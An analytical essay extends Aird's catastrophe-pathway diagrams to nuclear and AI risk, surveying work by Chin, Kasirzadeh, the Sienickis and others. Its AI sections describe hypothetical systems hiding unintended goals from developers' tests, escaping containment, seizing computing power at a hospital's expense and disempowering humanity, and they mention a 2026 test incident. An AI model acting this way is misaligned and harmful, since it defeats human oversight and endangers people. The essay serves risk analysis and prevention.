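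### Aird's later work on nuclear risk

Aird returned to the order of events when he studied nuclear risk at Rethink Priorities. His review with Aldred was to sort possible goals into four groups:

- reducing the odds of a nuclear conflict
- making a conflict less harmful if it happens
- improving resilience and recovery
- cross-cutting work, such as building up the research field, and other goals with indirect effects

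The first three groups correspond closely to prevention, mitigation and recovery. The last has no counterpart in the 2020 diagrams.

Aird and Aldred finished only the part on reducing the odds of conflict. They tentatively judged this group the least promising for additional effort, partly because the nuclear security community already works on some of its goals. This is consistent with the invented example, in which halving the probability of the harmful event had the largest effect, because they were judging how much more good extra work would do, which depends on how hard the next reduction is. They had not written up most of their reasoning, so readers have little to check the judgment against.

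The finished part considers effects beyond nuclear risk. Aird and Aldred expected that reducing armed conflict in general would moderately lower nuclear risk, and thought it might also slow the development of other dangerous technologies and make global governance easier. They judged that complete nuclear disarmament would greatly reduce nuclear risk but was almost impossible to achieve, and worried that it could lead to more conventional wars and more work on other dangerous weapons. A diagram of nuclear war alone would show the benefit of disarmament but leave out these possible harms.

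In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022), Aird divided the paths from nuclear weapons to long-term harm into relatively direct and indirect ones. His main direct path is a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone, followed soon by existential catastrophe. The indirect paths include nuclear war "serving as an existential risk factor". Someone concerned with direct paths would concentrate on wars with many powerful warheads aimed at densely populated places, while someone concerned with indirect paths would also care about ten detonations over cities, or 400 against missile silos, because either could disrupt international relations. Aird wanted to give some attention to both kinds of path.

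Aird was unsure how strong the indirect paths were. In the *Appendix* to his nuclear research ideas, he proposed that someone draw a causal diagram of the paths from nuclear weapons to long-term harms or benefits, and pointed to the 2020 post for examples. He suggested that a small war between India and Pakistan might lead to further conflicts, new weapons of mass destruction or less cooperation on AI, but he did not know whether this was plausible, or even whether a small nuclear war would make the long-term future worse or better.

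## Artificial intelligence: the paths drawn and the paths left out

Aird mentions AI only briefly in the text of his 2020 post. His examples of implementation include running an AI system outside the lab and stockpiling a pathogen. He counts both safer laboratories and procedures that keep an AI from "getting out into the real world" without deliberate deployment as research-accident prevention. He puts norms of caution and altruism at leading AI labs under implementation-related prevention.

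AI plays no important part in Aird's example of a nuclear war. If AI did significantly influence the launch decisions, the war would presumably belong on the technological path, which starts with the development of the launch software. Aird gives no rule for how much the software has to contribute before the starting point changes.

### An AI path through the steps

This example applies Aird's definitions to AI but does not come from his post. A company trains a system that can plan and act for long periods without supervision. The system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and their tests do not detect this.

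| Step | What happens in the example | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Development of hazardous information | Researchers train the system | A decision to build something less capable |
| Spread | Thieves copy the system's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour | Better information security |
| Implementation | A buyer runs the copy and gives it internet access | Limits on who can obtain the necessary computers |
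| Harmful event | The system disables a hospital's network while acquiring more computing power, and a patient dies | Restrictions on what the system can reach |
| Civilizational collapse | Copies of the system disrupt power, payments and transport almost everywhere for years | A way to shut the copies down, and backups that work offline |
| Existential catastrophe | Survivors never rebuild | Stores of tools and knowledge |

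This long route depends on a theft, but the company could deploy the system itself. AI companies routinely take this direct path from development to implementation, whereas for a pathogen it required military scientists who were willing to release it. Keeping the training method secret would therefore offer little protection against a careless developer, which is a good reason to care about norms at AI labs.

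The system could also cause harm during testing, or go from a first harmful event to existential catastrophe without a collapse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps a fictional scenario of this last kind, in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover seldom describe the physical steps, and instead present catastrophe as the default result of building such a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, holds that an extinction argument must explain more, because an AI that wrecked global institutions would still need another way to kill people who live far apart and depend on those institutions to very different degrees.

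Recovery would also work differently than after a pandemic. An AI system might still be running after the collapse and might obstruct rebuilding, in which case seed banks would help little. Or the collapse might cut off the electricity and spare parts the system needs, which would remove the danger.

### Testing and internal use

In July 2026, an AI model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute acted against a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. The closest category in Aird's diagrams is probably research accidents, if testing counts as part of development. But the accident path leads directly from development to a harmful event, so it leaves out incidents that reach outsiders without harming them. Anyone estimating how often accidents cause harm would want to record these near misses separately.

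AI companies also use unreleased models internally. An unreleased model that writes a company's software is still "in the lab", so by Aird's wording its use might count as development, but its mistakes could already have real consequences. If implementation began only at public release, a safety check just before that step could come after months of internal use. For AI, it would make more sense to say that implementation begins when people first let a system take consequential actions, whether or not it has outside users.

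### What Aird set aside

Plateauing, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination were not the only things that Aird had not designed the diagrams to capture. He also listed:

- slow catastrophes, such as global warming, which give people more time to adapt but may create longer-lasting conditions
- concerns about the long-term future other than catastrophe, such as how to reach an especially good one
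- feedback loops, other effects that run backwards along a path, and interactions between risks
- numerical estimates of risks and of the cost-effectiveness of interventions

Aird expected the diagrams could capture some of these cases anyway, serve as a starting point for thinking about them, or be adapted to capture them well. He also hoped to explore which risks need substantially different diagrams. AI is a good test of how far the diagrams can be adapted, because some of the most discussed AI risks are slow, involve feedback, or have no obvious first disaster.

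### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

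Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance is widespread. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse. Riots break out among people who have lost trust in institutions, governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

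The events from the cyberattack onwards fit Aird's diagram fairly well, as a harmful event followed by collapse, but the preceding years do not. Someone who started the analysis at the cyberattack would naturally want to protect power grids, which would help, but a society in this condition might still collapse after a different shock.

One could adapt the diagram by treating the earlier damage as risk factors that make collapse more likely and recovery less likely. This would capture much of the hypothesis but omit the feedback. In Kasirzadeh's account, disruptions amplify one another and reduce society's ability to correct itself, so the probabilities would keep changing as harm accumulated. It would also be hard to separate prevention from mitigation, because small harms would have begun years before anyone recognised a crisis.

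The scenario is a thought experiment that makes the accumulative path easier to understand but does not show how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also does not say how much damage would be too much. The last step has the least support, because Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely difficult but does not explain why every later generation would fail to rebuild. The Sienickis argue that a claim of irreversible collapse needs such an explanation, since even a very long disruption may eventually end.

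Chin offers a small historical precedent for a slow build-up followed by a sudden failure. In May 2010, one large sell order and the automated trading that followed sent American stock indices down sharply, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The crash took minutes, though automated trading had been spreading for years. But the indices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the episode doesn't support the claim that such failures are irreversible.

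### Losing influence without a disaster

Humanity could also lose control of its future without a collapse or even an acute disaster. The Sienickis describe people and institutions handing one decision after another to AI systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each handover might be reasonable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the rules. People might remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge while losing their actual influence.

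Aird's direct path from a harmful event to existential catastrophe does not cover gradual disempowerment. The path skips collapse but still begins with an event, and it may be impossible to say when gradual disempowerment began. Flawed realisation, one of the types of catastrophe he set aside, may be a closer match.

The Sienickis make room for such cases by splitting the probability of an existential outcome in two:

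P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of their three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and C is a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause. Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(C) is 5%, Q is 90%, and the probability of E without C is 0.3%. The total probability of E is then 0.5% (5% × 10%) plus 0.3%, or 0.8%. Even if Q were 100%, the 0.3% would remain. An analyst may drop that term only by explicitly assuming it is zero.

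Delegation leads to an existential outcome only if the loss of influence is extensive and permanent, since people often delegate decisions and later take them back. The Sienickis acknowledge that judging this loss involves values, such as which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a prosperous, automated society and still disagree about whether it belongs in Aird's last box.

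In Chin's more material version of gradual loss of control, AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Preventing this early would be difficult because people want capable AI for its benefits. Chin therefore concentrates on later steps, mainly managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. "Hazardous information" is an awkward name for the start of this path, because the technology works as intended and may do a great deal of good.

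### When AI speeds up AI research

Aird's main chain runs from development to implementation. An AI system that helps design its successor adds an arrow from implementation back to development. Each pass around this loop could shorten the time until the next system and leave less time to check it. If developers rely on a system with a hidden flaw to build or test the next one, the flaw might also carry over.

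The Sienickis express a related concern as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is AI systems' capability to produce consequential effects, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens if capability grows faster than control. The Sienickis caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The gap may already be dangerous without widening, or may widen and still leave an adequate safety margin. AI could also speed up research on control, so adding the loop to a diagram does not show whether the loop makes catastrophe more likely.

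For sudden loss of control, Chin recommends halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. In Aird's diagram, this halt would look like any other intervention on the development step. Only a diagram with the backward arrow would show why stopping then might matter more than stopping earlier or later.

### Later maps of AI risk

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen mapped indirect paths that did not depend on human-level AI. Their graph starts with the AI of that time, passes through its effects on cybersecurity, social media, and relations between states, corporations and citizens, and ends with established sources of existential risk. For example, rivalry over AI could raise tension between major powers, which might then go to war and use nuclear or biological weapons.

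Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that relations between states affected five of their six sources of risk, while relations between states and citizens affected only one, the possibility of a stable repressive regime. They tentatively suggested giving more research attention to relations between states, but called such deductions speculative because the number of lines in a graph does not show how strong each effect is. They also deliberately said little about AI's benefits, so their graph of how AI could increase existential risk cannot show whether it does so on balance.

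Chin drew a separate pathway for each of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

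In Chin's scheme, a hazard can be something other than information, such as energy-intensive data centres, so the scheme covers some slow risks that Aird's leaves out. But the "event" is then hard to identify. Chin acknowledges that environmental harm builds up continuously without a single trigger, and that almost anything could trigger a war in a tense enough world. The pathways have no probabilities, and each flowchart shows only one scenario. The three-part summaries also end with the consequence, so they leave out Aird's useful distinction between a collapse and a failure to recover from it.

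### Fault trees and bowties

The two engineering methods that Aird recommended in December 2020 would add a different kind of structure. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" gates if all of them must occur or "or" gates if any one is enough.

Suppose the unwanted event is that an AI system operates outside its developers' control. It might get out during testing, but only if it tries to, containment fails, and nobody notices in time. With invented probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, the "and" gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the company deploys a system with a hidden flaw and a 1% chance that someone steals one. If the three routes are independent, the "or" gate gives

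1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0395, or just under 4%.

As with the steps of Aird's chain, each probability under the "and" gate has to be estimated given the earlier failures. A rushed schedule could weaken both containment and monitoring. If a containment failure meant a 90% chance that nobody noticed, the probability of the testing route would rise from 1% to 1.8%.

A bowtie diagram shows one event in the middle, connected by lines to its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. Many bowties also show what could weaken each barrier, such as commercial pressure to shorten safety tests. This gives risk factors a natural place, which they don't have in Aird's diagrams.

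The middle event does not have to be harmful. If it were "an AI model acts against outsiders without permission", the July 2026 test could appear in the diagram as a case where the event happened without serious consequences. For AI, this may be the most useful change to Aird's scheme, because near misses could provide evidence about the barriers before anyone gets hurt.

Neither method deals well with gradual change. Standard fault trees treat events as either happening or not, and bowties run in one direction. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts use to look for unsafe interactions between people and machines, even when no single part has failed. It would suit Kasirzadeh's scenario better, but analysts would have to describe who controls what in much more detail than Aird's boxes do.

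### How much detail a reader can follow

Each of these additions makes a diagram larger. Alexey Turchin, who commented on the post as avturchin, recommended fewer than ten elements after his own map of global risks proved hard to read. Aird's six steps and two non-technological starting points make eight elements, and the three types of intervention bring the total to eleven. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph has fifteen labelled elements and needs a colour key to explain the connections, even though it leaves out interventions.

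Turchin based his limit on experience rather than an experiment, and specialists may manage with more. Chin's separate pathways are easier to read because each covers only one risk, but they make it easier to overlook connections between risks, such as a race to develop AI that leads to both a cyberattack and a war.

The day after publishing the post, Aird offered to work with specialists, including people who knew AI safety or machine learning, on a more detailed diagram of a single risk. For AI, even one risk may need several small diagrams. A bowtie diagram could cover a model that acts without permission, a feedback loop could show AI speeding up its own development, and another diagram could follow the gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines.
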